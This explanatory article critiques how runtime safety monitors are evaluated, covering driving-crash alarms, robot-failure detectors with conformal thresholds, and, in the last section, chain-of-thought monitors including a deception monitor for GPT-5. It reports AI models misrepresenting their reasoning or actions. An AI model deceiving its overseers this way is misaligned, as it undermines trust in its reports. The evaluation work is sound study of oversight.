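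The paper's abstract highlights a larger gain in recall on unsafe frames that the first monitor had missed. The first monitor's recall on those frames is zero by definition, so almost any retraining would look like progress. The comparison with random trips is again more useful. On the highway, the search raised recall on those frames to 31%, compared with 14% for random trips. The researchers did not report trip scores for the retrained monitor.

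### An alarm that always sounds

An alarm that sounds on every trip has perfect recall and a precision equal to the base rate p, so its F1 score is

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

On a scale of 0 to 100, this comes to 50.0 on the highway, where p = 1/3, and 85.7 at the intersection, where p = 3/4. The next table adds this alarm to the monitors in the study, at the 5% setting.

| Monitor | Highway: crash trips with alarm (of 25) | Highway: safe trips with alarm (of 50) | Highway F1 | Intersection: crash trips with alarm (of 99) | Intersection: safe trips with alarm (of 33) | Intersection F1 |
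|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 25 | 50 | 50.0 | 99 | 33 | 85.7 |
| Time to collision | 0 | unknown | 0.0 | 99 | 33 | 85.7 |
| Safe-distance rules | 3 | 7 | 17.1 | 32 | 8 | 46.0 |
| Autoencoder | 24 | 50 | 48.5 | 82 | 32 | 77.0 |
| EvoEye | 25 | 42 | 54.3 | 98 | 26 | 87.9 |

Time to collision is the time until two vehicles would hit each other if they kept moving as they are. At the intersection, the time-to-collision monitor raised an alarm on all 132 trips, so it gets exactly the same trip-level F1 score as the permanent alarm, even though it was not on all the time. Its median warning came 1.1 seconds before the crash, and 51% of the frames with an alarm were unsafe. It probably reacts whenever another vehicle comes close, which seems to happen on every trip through this intersection.

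EvoEye beats the permanent alarm by 4.3 points on the highway and 2.2 at the intersection. Its advantage on the highway comes from eight trips without an alarm, all of them safe. Eight trips picked at random from the 75 would all be safe about 3% of the time. This is some evidence, though not overwhelming, that the monitor can distinguish crash trips from safe ones at this threshold.

F1 is also a poor way to choose a threshold here. At the 1% setting, EvoEye raised an alarm on 64 of the 99 crash trips at the intersection and on only four of the 33 safe ones. Most people would prefer this to a permanent alarm, but its F1 of 76.6 is nine points lower.

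Youden's index, which is recall minus the false positive rate, gives a more sensible comparison. It is zero for a monitor that always raises an alarm and for one that guesses at random. At the intersection, EvoEye's index is 53 percentage points at the 1% setting and 20 at the 5% setting. On the highway, it is 24 and 16 points at the same settings.

### How stray alarms become detected crashes

Cheng, Briand and Xie warn that false alarms inflated the trip recall of some of the other monitors. Their example is the safe-distance monitor, which applies a published set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. On the highway, it was credited with detecting three of the 25 crashes, but it raised alarms only in safe frames. Its recall was therefore 12% by trip and 0% by frame.

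The autoencoder, modelled on SelfOracle but given Apollo's messages instead of camera images, is an even clearer case. On the highway, it raised an alarm in 11% of unsafe frames and about 7% of safe ones, so by frame it was only slightly better than chance. By trip, its recall was 96%, but it also raised an alarm on every safe trip, and its F1 was lower than that of an alarm that is always on.

Suppose a useless monitor raises an alarm in a random share q of all frames, independently of what is happening on the road. The chance that at least one alarm falls within an event of L frames is

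1 − (1 − q)^L

With q = 5% and L = 60 (a three-second event at 20 frames a second), this is 1 − 0.95^60, or 95%. The trip scores are even easier to inflate, because an alarm anywhere in the trip counts. The average highway trip has 434 frames, so at least one random alarm is practically certain.

Real alarms come in clusters, so this calculation exaggerates the effect. If the same 5% of frames came in bursts of 20, a burst would overlap a given 60-frame event only about 18% of the time, but at least one would still occur in about two-thirds of 434-frame trips.

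To rule out stray alarms, the researchers required alarms in three consecutive frames. Independent random alarms on 5% of frames would produce such a run in a 60-frame event less than 1% of the time. At the 5% setting, EvoEye still caught all 25 highway crashes and its recall at the intersection fell only from 99% to 92%, so its alarms on crash trips were not just isolated frames.

The false alarms also often lasted several frames. Requiring a high score for three frames in a row reduced the number of safe highway trips with an alarm only from 42 to 39. Three frames last 0.15 seconds, and the network's inputs for neighbouring frames share four of their five frames, so a spurious high score will often last that long. The rule was more useful at the intersection, where it reduced the number of safe trips with an alarm from 26 to 18.

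### Point adjustment

Researchers who look for anomalies in sensor data had a more serious version of this problem. Their data are time series, such as readings from a water treatment plant, in which one anomaly can last for hundreds or thousands of time steps. From 2018, many of them used a scoring rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags at least one point in an anomaly, the evaluator counts every point in that anomaly as detected, then calculates precision and recall over points.

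The rule rests on the reasonable idea that one alert during an anomaly is enough for an operator to act. But it counts one lucky hit in a 1,000-point anomaly as 1,000 true positives, while a false alarm still counts as only one false positive. EvoEye's trip scores at least count crashes and safe trips the same way, so a monitor that raises alarms indiscriminately loses precision.

In 2022, Kim, Choi and colleagues, in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, worked out how well random scores would do under point adjustment. Their printed formula for recall contains an extra division that can make it negative for short anomalies, but the correct version is the same expression as above, 1 − (1 − q)^L. If anomalies make up a share g of all points, then

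precision = g × recall / (g × recall + (1 − g) × q)

Suppose one 1,000-point anomaly makes up 5% of the data, and a detector flags 0.5% of points at random. Point adjustment raises the detector's recall from 0.5% to 99%, its precision from 5% to 91% and its F1 from about 1% to 95%.

Kim and colleagues then compared random scores with seven published detectors on five common datasets. With point adjustment, random scores had the highest F1 on four of the five, ranging from 0.93 to 0.97. The exception was a set of recordings from server machines, where anomalies last only about 90 points on average, so a random alarm is more likely to miss them.

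The published detectors' unadjusted scores were not very encouraging either. In data from a NASA Mars mission, 10.5% of points are anomalous, so flagging every point gives an F1 of 0.19. The seven detectors scored between 0.19 and 0.22 on this data. Only one did better than an untrained neural network on more than one of the five datasets.

### Events, ranges and tolerance zones

A simple remedy is to count each event once, as the 2024 benchmark *TimeSeriesBench* does, so that a long anomaly earns no more credit than a short one. Kim and colleagues proposed applying point adjustment only when the detector has flagged more than K% of an anomaly. Raising K then makes the result much worse for random anomaly scores but hardly changes it for a good detector.

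*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends the composite F-score when one warning during an anomaly is enough. It combines recall counted by event with precision counted by point. Applied to the Apollo results at the 5% setting, it separates the monitors much better than trip-level F1 does:

| Monitor | Highway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | 7 | 27 |
| Time to collision | 0 | 68 |
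| EvoEye | 36 | 83 |

The permanent alarm now scores badly because most of the frames in any trip are safe. The paper's trip recall gives credit for a stray alarm early in a crash trip, so these scores still do too. Counting a crash as detected only if an alarm came close enough to it would fix this.

Tatbul, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Precision and Recall for Time Series*, give partial credit for each event. The recall for one event is

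α × existence + (1 − α) × overlap

Existence is 1 if an alarm covers any part of the event and 0 otherwise. Overlap is the share of the event that alarms cover, and the evaluator can reduce it if the alarm keeps stopping and starting. The evaluator also chooses α. If α is 0.5 and one unbroken alarm covers 15 frames of a 60-frame event, the recall for that event is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 62.5%. If the same 15 frames were split into three pieces and the evaluator divided the overlap by three, the recall would be about 54%.

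Frames can have different weights too. If the weights fall steadily from 60 for the first frame to 1 for the last, an alarm covering the first 15 frames has an overlap of 43%, and one covering the last 15 has 7%. That would suit collision warnings, where an alarm in the last moments is almost worthless. But evaluators can change the result by changing the weights or α, so they need to fix both before the test and report them. With α = 1, the measure becomes plain event recall, and random alarms score well again.

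Current benchmarks often use VUS-PR, which surrounds each anomaly with a tolerance zone where alarms earn partial credit, then averages the area under the precision-recall curve over many zone lengths. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Liu and Paparrizos recommend it for their benchmark of 1,070 series, partly because a detector that reacts slightly late would otherwise score much lower. The benchmark still reports a point-adjusted F1 among its nine measures, according to *Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026).

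Tolerance zones can themselves reward lucky guesses. In *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that random scores had an average VUS-PR of 0.03 without a zone and 0.16 with zones of up to 128 time steps. Their alternative measure chooses each anomaly's zone based on how much the zone improves the result beyond what a random detector would gain. Random scores got 0.04 on this measure.

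Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether detectors with no skill could score well on the newer measures. A good score was at least 90% of that achieved by the best of six real detectors. A single random attempt reached this level on at most 11% of 250 series under any of the newer measures.

But when Lyu kept only the best of 41 attempts, the no-skill detectors reached the standard on 60% of series under AUC-ROC and on only 8% under AUC-PR or VUS-PR. When anomalies are rare, a random detector's AUC-ROC varies a lot between attempts, so the best of many can look excellent, while its AUC-PR stays close to the base rate. Affiliation F1, which gives credit for being near an anomaly, did worst, with the no-skill detectors reaching the standard on 98% of series. Researchers who train a driving monitor several times and publish the best version should therefore report how many they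 tried.

### A warning 4.2 seconds ahead

At the 5% setting, EvoEye's median warning came 4.2 seconds before the crash on the highway and 2.8 seconds before it at the intersection. The frame labels cover only the last three seconds before a crash, so an alarm that begins 4.2 seconds before one counts as a false positive when scored by frame, even though it counts as a correct detection when scored by trip.

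If lead time is measured from the first alarm, as it usually is, at least 13 of the 25 highway warnings began in frames labelled safe. Some of the monitor's false positives were therefore useful early warnings, but most can't have been. Even if every highway warning had begun 4.2 seconds ahead and continued without a break, the 1.2 seconds labelled safe would account for only 600 of the monitor's roughly 2,200 false positive frames.

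The paper also does not report recall by event, which is the share of the 25 crashes that had an alarm in the last three seconds. EvoEye raised an alarm in about 607 unsafe frames on the highway. Each crash has at most 60 unsafe frames, so these alarms came from at least 11 crashes and possibly all 25. Recall by event could therefore be anywhere from 44% to 100%.

The researchers point out that a longer lead time is not necessarily better. Random alarms on 5% of frames would typically begin about a second into the trip, so their lead time would be almost as long as the trip. An average highway trip lasts about 22 seconds, so EvoEye's median lead time of 4.2 seconds suggests that its alarms tend to come near the crash. Trips with a crash may be shorter than average, which would weaken this evidence.

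Evaluators could avoid the conflict between the two scores by setting a minimum and maximum lead time in advance, for example one second and six seconds. Tatbul and colleagues give the example of hard braking in a self-driving car, which can come too late, or too early and startle the passengers.

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) measures how much late detection matters by letting the simulated car brake. The car drives towards a cylinder at the edge of its path and would always hit it without braking. The experiment compares three ways of choosing which area in front of the car to monitor. With a simple parallelogram, the monitor detected the cylinder in 100% of trials, but the car still hit it in 36.1% of them, because on tight bends the cylinder entered the parallelogram only when the car was too close to stop. With an area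 that followed the car's curved path, the monitor also detected the cylinder every time, and the car never hit it.

The third area, a narrower strip, missed the cylinder in 57.74% of trials but has a listed collision rate of only 1.03%. Every miss must have ended in a collision, so the 1.03% presumably covers only trials in which the car received a command to stop. The car hit the cylinder in about 58% of all trials.

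### What 25 crashes out of 25 can prove

EvoEye's 100% trip recall on the highway is based on 25 crashes. If its true recall were r, it would catch all 25 with probability r^25, which is about 2.5% when r is 86%. By the usual convention, the 95% confidence interval for recall therefore runs from 86% to 100%, and a recall of 86% would mean missing one crash in seven.

For any test without a miss, the lower limit r satisfies

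r^n = 0.025

where n is the number of crashes. Showing that recall is at least 99% would take 368 crashes without a miss. The intersection result is more precise because the test had more crashes there: 98 out of 99 gives an interval from 94.5% to almost 100%.

Frames can't be treated as independent cases in the same way, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. The highway test has 1,242 unsafe frames, but they come from only 25 crashes. The margin of error on the 49% frame recall would be about three percentage points if the frames were independent, and about 20 points if the frames before each crash were all hits or all misses. The real margin is somewhere in between, and evaluators can estimate it by repeatedly drawing whole trips at random from the test set and recalculating recall each time.

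These intervals account only for chance in which trips were tested, not for differences between the simulated highway and a real one or for kinds of crash the simulator did not produce.

Small samples are a bigger problem on real roads, where each trial takes much longer to set up. In *REACT*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested a collision warning system with real cars at 15 to 25 km/h. The system calculates a risk level from the speed, mass and distance of nearby vehicles, and tells the driver by voice what to do. The team staged four kinds of conflict: a car ahead braking, a car cutting in, a car approaching from behind, and two cars meeting at an intersection. They report 100% safe avoidance, with no missed dangers and no false alarms.

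The text mentions 16 trials, but the table of results lists only eight tests for REACT. The other eight were probably comparison drives without its warnings. With no misses, the true recall could be as low as 79% if there were 16 trials, or 63% if there were eight.

The experiment is too small to show that REACT misses fewer dangers than human drivers do. Drivers without the warnings had a miss rate of 25%, which would be two misses in eight tests, while REACT's rate was zero. If two misses fell at random among 16 tests, both would be among the drivers' eight 23% of the time.

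REACT's "warning time" also differs from lead time. It is the time between the other car changing its behaviour and the warning, so a lower value means a faster reaction. When another car cut in, REACT took 1.7 seconds and the drivers took 0.6. The abstract's "warning lead time < 0.4 s" is the difference between REACT's timing and the drivers' in two of the other situations, and does not measure how long before a collision the warning came.

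The 0% false alarm rate is harder to assess because Huang and colleagues do not say how many harmless situations they tested. All four scenarios were meant to be dangerous. Even if eight safe drives had produced no alarms, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 37% per drive.

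## Robots run by learned policies: setting the alarm threshold with a statistical guarantee

Testers can run far more trials with a robot arm than with real cars. An attempt to fold a towel or stack a block is short, and it ends in success or failure. The arm is controlled by a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and joint positions into movements and is usually trained on human demonstrations. The monitor has to predict during an attempt whether the robot will fail, which normally means not finishing the task within a time limit.

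Three monitors from 2025 use different information:

- FAIL-Detect, which Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) presented in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, learns only from successful runs. Its best version measures how unusual the robot's observations are.
- SAFE, the subject of *SAFE* (2025), learns from successful and failed runs. It monitors vision-language-action models, which are large networks that follow written instructions such as "close the drawer", and calculates its score from their internal activity.
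- FIPER, from Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, learns only from successful runs and combines two scores, one for unfamiliar observations and one for indecisive movements.

All three can set their alarm thresholds by conformal prediction, a method that limits the false positive rate. SelfOracle's threshold relied on its errors following a gamma distribution, but conformal prediction works for any distribution of scores. The limit applies only to runs like those used for calibration, and the false positive rate often exceeded it when the robots faced new objects or tasks.

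### A threshold from 99 successful runs

Suppose engineers want at most 5% of successful runs to have a false alarm.

1. They let the robot work until it has completed the task 99 times, and record the monitor's score at every step.
2. They keep only the highest score from each run, its peak.
3. They sort the 99 peaks from lowest to highest and use the 95th as the threshold.
4. In a new run, the monitor raises an alarm if the score ever exceeds that threshold.

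For n successful runs and a false alarm target δ, the threshold is the k-th lowest peak, where k is rounded up to a whole number:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95

When the peak of a new successful run under the same conditions is added to the sorted list of 99, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

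The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineers might have collected. They will collect only one set, and the false positive rate of the resulting threshold will usually be between 2% and 10%. More calibration runs narrow this range.

With too few successful runs, no threshold gives the guarantee. A 5% target needs at least 19, because with fewer, k is larger than n. Römer and colleagues had ten for each of their two real-world tasks, so the lowest target they could have guaranteed was 1/11, or about 9.1%. They averaged their results over ten targets from 1% to 10%, but ten runs were enough only for the 10% target. Xu and colleagues aimed for 5% but used only 12 to 18 runs to set the width of their threshold band for one of their real tasks.

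### What the limit says about missed failures

The calculation uses no failed runs, so the guarantee does not cover recall. A monitor that gave each run a random score would meet the 5% limit on false alarms and catch 5% of failures.

FAIL-Detect did much better than that. Xu and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks, such as placing a square nut on a rod, with 1,000 to 2,000 test runs per condition for their main policy. They also had a real two-armed robot fold a towel and clean up a spill, with 20 or 50 test runs per condition. They report balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm.

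If the false positive rate had been exactly 5%, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean a recall of 57%. These averages also appear to use whichever version of the score did best in each test, and an operator could not have known beforehand which version that would be.

Precision still depends on the base rate. If a robot fails in 2% of its attempts, a monitor with a recall of 57% and a false positive rate of 5% has a precision of 19%.

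To limit misses, engineers can apply the same method to failed runs. With 99 of them, they would use the fifth-lowest peak as the threshold and raise an alarm whenever a run reaches it. A new failure of the same kind would stay below that threshold 5% of the time, so recall would be 95% on average. But this calibration doesn't limit false alarms, and even an alarm in the last second of a run counts as a catch.

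It also requires 99 failures that resemble future ones. Römer and colleagues avoid failure data because causing failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and there are too many ways to fail. With data from both successful and failed runs, engineers could calculate a threshold from each. If the threshold from failures is at least as high as the one from successes, any threshold between them satisfies both limits. Otherwise, engineers have to relax a limit or find a better score.

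### New objects and new tasks

To test changed conditions in the towel-folding task, Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula next to it before the robot started. In the spill task, they replaced the usual white towel with a green one. Thresholds calibrated in normal conditions sometimes flagged nearly every successful run. Calibrating on successful runs from the changed setting worked better, but someone would first have to notice the change and collect those runs.

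Xu and colleagues suggest that some flagged successes should perhaps count as failures, because the robot moved slowly or jerkily. That may be reasonable if smooth movement matters, but the testers would have to make it a requirement beforehand. Relabelling runs because the monitor flagged them would make any monitor look better.

SAFE's problem is harder because it must work on tasks absent from both its training and its calibration. The simulated tests included ten household tasks with 50 runs each for three vision-language-action models, and eight other tasks with 100 runs each. A real robot arm attempted 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures per task. The researchers held back some tasks at random and repeated the experiment with different selections. The table compares the simpler of SAFE's two versions with a method that measures how close the model's internal activity is to stored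 examples of success and failure.

| AUC-ROC | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: SAFE | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Simulation: distance to stored examples | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Real arm: SAFE | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Real arm: distance to stored examples | 0.80 | 0.60 |

SAFE generalised fairly well in simulation, but on the real arm its score for new tasks was not far above guessing. The researchers suspect that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

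The false alarm limit did not reliably carry over to new tasks either. With thresholds calibrated on familiar tasks, SAFE exceeded the limit on new tasks in three of the five combinations of model and test. None of the competing methods stayed within the limit in all five.

### Fifty chances of a false alarm

If an engineer sets a separate threshold for each step, so that 5% of successful runs exceed it at that step, false alarms add up over a run, as they did over the Apollo trips. With 50 independent steps, 92% of successful runs would have at least one false alarm. Even when neighbouring steps have similar scores, the share can be far above 5%. The 99-run method avoids this problem because it calibrates on the highest score in each run.

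A constant threshold has a drawback, though. Scores often start low and rise during an attempt, so a threshold high enough for the end of a run may be too high to catch early trouble. A conformal band solves this by splitting the successful runs into two groups. The first group gives the mean score μ(t) at each step and a scale s(t) for how much scores vary. For each run i in the second group, the engineer finds its largest rise above the mean:

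Rᵢ = max over t of (scoreᵢ(t) − μ(t)) / s(t)

The threshold at step t is μ(t) + q × s(t), where q is the suitable quantile of these values. The threshold changes during the run, but each calibration run contributes only one number, so the limit covers the whole run.

Römer and colleagues compared these methods using FIPER. To measure unfamiliarity, FIPER trains one network to copy a random network's outputs on successful runs. The copy becomes inaccurate when the observations are new. To measure indecision, FIPER samples many next movements and calculates their entropy, which is low if they form a few tight clusters and high if they are scattered. Variance would be misleading because it can be high when a robot could pass an obstacle on either the left or the right, which doesn't necessarily mean the robot is in trouble.

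FIPER normally raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds. This cannot produce more false alarms than either score alone, so the limit still holds. The tests consisted of 1,500 runs on three simulated tasks and 20 runs on each of two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table. Detection time is measured as a share of the maximum run length.

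| Alarm when | Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Detection time, caught failures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Constant, whole run | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Both scores are high | Conformal band, whole run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores are high | Separate for each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score is high | Constant, whole run | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The separate thresholds produced more than twice as many false alarms as either whole-run method. Even the whole-run methods had false alarm rates well above the average target of 5.5%. The most likely reason is that most of the successful test runs involved changed objects or starting positions. The researchers also used the same runs to train and calibrate the monitor, which strictly speaking breaks the guarantee. When either score could trigger an alarm, two limits of 5.5% should have allowed at most 11%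 false alarms, but the measured rate was 57%.

FIPER's main results are a balanced accuracy of 78% and a detection time of 30%. Both come from the separate thresholds, the only type that the paper's proof does not cover. Römer and colleagues chose that type because it did best across the test tasks. The 78% is an average that gives each of the five tasks equal weight. Balanced accuracy was about 70% on the three simulated tasks and 90% on the two real ones, which had only 40 test runs between them.

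### Detection times that leave out missed failures

In the table, the constant threshold seems to give slightly earlier alarms than the band, at 45% of the maximum run length against 47%. But it missed 41% of failures, and the band missed 28%. If every missed failure counts as detected at the end of the maximum run length, the averages become

- Constant: 0.59 × 45% + 0.41 × 100% = 68%
- Band: 0.72 × 47% + 0.28 × 100% = 62%

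The order reverses, though these figures are approximate because the published ones are averages over tasks. *SAFE* counts missed failures as detected at the end. Xu and colleagues seem to leave them out, since they give no detection time for monitors that never raised an alarm.

Römer and colleagues propose measuring accuracy and speed together, using a version of balanced accuracy that gives less credit for late alarms. A failure caught after a share D of the maximum run length earns 1 − D instead of 1. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, and so does one that always raises an alarm at the first step. FIPER scored 0.65 with separate thresholds, 0.62 with the band and 0.61 with the constant threshold. That is a small gain for doubling the false alarms, but it may be worthwhile if a failure could injure someone and a pause does little harm.

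Measuring detection time as a percentage of the maximum run length can also make alarms look early. For the chair task, the maximum was 22 steps, but an average attempt took eight. FIPER's average detection time of 27% corresponds to step 6, when an average attempt is three-quarters over.

Run length can reveal the outcome, because some simulators stop a run as soon as the robot succeeds but let failures continue until the time limit. *SAFE* points out that a monitor that used elapsed time as its score would then separate successes from failures perfectly. To prevent this, *SAFE* compares scores only up to the length of the shortest run for each task.

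STAC, an older monitor that adds up inconsistencies between successive planned movements, benefits from long runs in the same way. In Xu and colleagues' nut task, it took an average of 352 steps to detect a failure, while an average successful run took 151. Replacing its constant threshold with a conformal band reduced the detection time to 119 steps.

Very early alarms are useful, but they may reflect a difficult task rather than a mistake by the robot. With one vision-language-action model, SAFE had already predicted 40% of failures by the end of the first step. At that point it could only have used the instruction, the starting scene and the model's first response to them.

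### Betting against a safety certificate

Conformal prediction needs successful runs for calibration, but *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) limits false alarms over a whole run without a calibration set. The method monitors a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state of the robot. B is never negative, it is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value at the next step is never higher than its current value. If these conditions hold, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of B, so at most 2% for a robot that starts at B = 0.02.

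Engineers often train B on data, so the third condition may be wrong from the start or stop holding when the robot or its surroundings change. To test it, the monitor acts like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets at each step that B will rise. Each bet multiplies the money by

1 + λ × (next B − current B)

The monitor sets the stake λ before the next value arrives, and keeps λ small enough that the money never becomes negative. If the certificate is valid, the bets break even or lose on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the money ever reaching 1/α to at most α. An alarm set at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of going off falsely during the whole run, however often the monitor checks. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

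With the simplest stake, λ = 1/B, the gambler's money equals the current B divided by the starting B. If B starts at 0.02, the alarm sounds when B reaches 0.40. Cao and colleagues instead adapt the stake to recent changes in B and stop betting when B has mostly been falling, so the gambler keeps money for later rises.

They tested the monitor on a simulated arm controlled by a vision-language-action model. They injected six faults, such as rotating the arm's movement commands or pushing its hand with a constant force, across three tasks and ten starting positions. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of the 180 faulty runs. They then made every alarm trigger a protective stop and compared three thresholds, using α = 10% and runs of up to 300 steps (15 seconds).

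| Money needed for an alarm | Limit on false alarms | Faulty runs with an alarm | Exits prevented, out of 83 | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7, rising to 10 | 27% | 76% | 64 | 52 steps |
| 10 throughout | 10% | 73% | 43 | 64 steps |
| 546, falling to 10 | 10% | 35% | 18 | 50.5 steps |

The low starting threshold prevented the most exits, but its guarantee allows false alarms in up to 27% of runs. Cao and colleagues used this setting for their main robot results. None of the 30 fault-free runs triggered an alarm at any setting, although a sample that small is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 12%.

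The median lead times in the first and last rows are almost equal, even though the last setting prevented fewer than a third as many exits as the first. The medians include only exits that had an earlier alarm. If the other exits were counted as having zero lead time, the median in the last row would probably be zero. Some faults pushed the arm out within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence.

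An alarm means that B is rising in a way the certificate rules out, but the arm does not always leave the workspace as a result. With the weaker push, it never left, yet half of the 30 runs had an alarm at the lowest starting threshold. Those alarms correctly detected the fault but were false alarms as predictions of an exit. Stopping the arm also reduced the number of those runs that completed the task from 12 to 10.

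Similarly, the guarantee limits alarms only while the certificate is valid, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a certificate trained on data may be invalid. They trained the robot's certificates on 20 fault-free runs per task. If a certificate is already invalid for a healthy robot, that robot can have any number of alarms without violating the guarantee. In a simple mathematical system for which they had proved the certificate valid, at most 0.9% of runs from any tested starting point had an alarm, compared with the 5% limit. The test can therefore be quite conservative, which probably lowers its recall.

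Both kinds of guarantee apply to a single run. A robot that makes 200 successful attempts a day under a 5% limit could have ten false alarms a day. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a day to 5%, engineers could limit the chance on each run to 0.025%. The gambler would then need 4,000 units instead of 20 to raise an alarm, and a conformal threshold would need at least 3,999 successful calibration runs.

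## Monitors that read a model's reasoning: driving models and chat assistants

Some models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. A monitor can compare this text with what the model then does. For example, a driving model may write that it will change lanes and then plan a path that stays in its lane. A chat assistant may write in its reasoning that a file would not open and then describe the file's contents in its answer.

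People or other models have to decide which plans were unsafe and which answers were deceptive, because no simulator records these automatically as it would a crash. A monitor's recall and precision depend on those decisions.

### Checking a driving plan against its explanation

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) studied Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from Nvidia. Ten times a second, it writes a short explanation (for example, that the car should slow down for a red light) and plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The researchers ran the model in a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real drives and collected 150 pairs of explanations and paths.

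The researchers first judged whether each explanation was reliable, meaning that it described the scene correctly, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. Two of them labelled 20 pairs to agree on the criteria. One then labelled the other 130, and the second independently labelled ten of those. They agreed on reliability for nine of the ten, and on the consistency and safety of the paths for all ten. Only 17 of the 150 paths were unsafe, so ten pairs would contain about one unsafe path. That is too few to show whether two people agree on what is unsafe.

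The researchers judged 100 explanations reliable and tested their monitors only on those. They called a path inconsistent if it contradicted, omitted or clearly departed from the stated manoeuvre, and unsafe if driving it would create a hazard.

| Human labels | Unsafe path | Safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent with the explanation | 7 | 19 |
| Consistent with the explanation | 2 | 72 |

Treating inconsistency as a warning of an unsafe path gives a recall of 78% (7/9), a precision of 27% (7/26) and a false positive rate of 21% (19/91). The 95% confidence interval for recall is wide, from 40% to 97%, because there were only nine unsafe paths.

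Selecting only reliable explanations also strengthens the link between inconsistency and danger. The manoeuvre in a reliable explanation is safe by definition, so a path that follows it will usually be safe too. An unreliable explanation might include swerving towards an oncoming car, and a path that did so would be dangerous even though it was consistent with the explanation.

The test left out eight of the 17 unsafe paths because their explanations were unreliable, but nobody would filter out such cases on the road. Over all 150 pairs, the recall of inconsistency could be anywhere from 7/17 (41%) to 15/17 (88%), depending on how many of those eight were inconsistent.

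### Fifteen unsafe paths and no safe ones

The automatic monitors prompt a language model to rate the consistency of each pair from 1 to 5, and raise an alarm at 1 or 2. One version gives the language model only the planned positions and speeds. The lane-aware version adds the path's position relative to the lane, so that following a bend does not look like a lane change. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the lane-aware monitor detected inconsistency with 84% precision and 81% recall.

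The table shows how the same alarms score against the safety labels. The last column gives results on a separate challenge set, for which the researchers ran Alpamayo in 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and picked out unsafe paths with reliable explanations. The time-headway monitor raises an alarm when another road user is within the area the car could reach in two seconds.

| Alarm | Unsafe paths flagged, of 9 | Safe paths flagged, of 91 | Precision | Challenge set: flagged, of 15 |
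|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human inconsistency labels | 7 | 19 | 27% | 10 |
| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | 28% | 7 |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 7 | 38 | 16% | 10 |
| Positions and speeds only, Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 28 | 15% | 7 |
| SelfOracle, simple autoencoder | 3 | 16 | 16% | 1 |
| Time headway | 4 | 33 | 11% | 4 |
| Always on | 9 | 91 | 9% | 15 |

The challenge set contains no safe paths, so a monitor that always raises an alarm gets the best result. The set can show which dangers a monitor misses, but not the monitor's precision or false positive rate, so Yu and colleagues report only the number of alarms.

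The annotators also disagreed more on the challenge set. The first found 19 suitable pairs, but the second agreed on the reliability of only 13 and on the consistency of 14 out of 18. After discussing the disagreements, they kept 15.

Speed limits the choice of judge. Jev 1.14, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text, took about a tenth of a second per pair and could nearly keep up with the car, but it flagged 42% of the safe paths. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged 23% but took 3.75 seconds per pair, long enough for the car to make 38 plans. The researchers did not time Claude Opus 5.5.

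The car may replace an unsafe plan a tenth of a second later, so an unsafe plan is not yet a failure. Requiring two inconsistent plans in a row raised one monitor's precision in detecting inconsistency from 58% to 88% but lowered its recall from 88% to 60%. Nobody has tested whether acting on the alarms would prevent crashes.

### 81% precision and 84% recall for GPT-5

The best-known figures for a deception monitor come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or the actions it took. The monitor, which checks the chain of thought, had 81% precision and 84% recall on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. OpenAI does not say how large the dataset was, where the deceptive conversations came from, what share of the total they made up or who did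 the labelling.

The monitor also flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3, an older model, and 2.1% of those from gpt-5-thinking, in conversations representative of real use. The dataset used to measure precision and recall may have been very different from this ordinary traffic. If half of the dataset's conversations were deceptive, the precision and recall would imply a false positive rate of 20%. But the false positive rate on gpt-5-thinking's ordinary traffic cannot have been much above 2%, because the monitor flagged only 2.1% of those responses in total. Either less than about 10% of the dataset was deceptive, or its honest conversations were much harder to classify than ordinary ones.

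If precision and recall were the same in real use, the true rate of deception would be

flagged share × precision / recall = 2.1% × 0.81 / 0.84 = 2.0%

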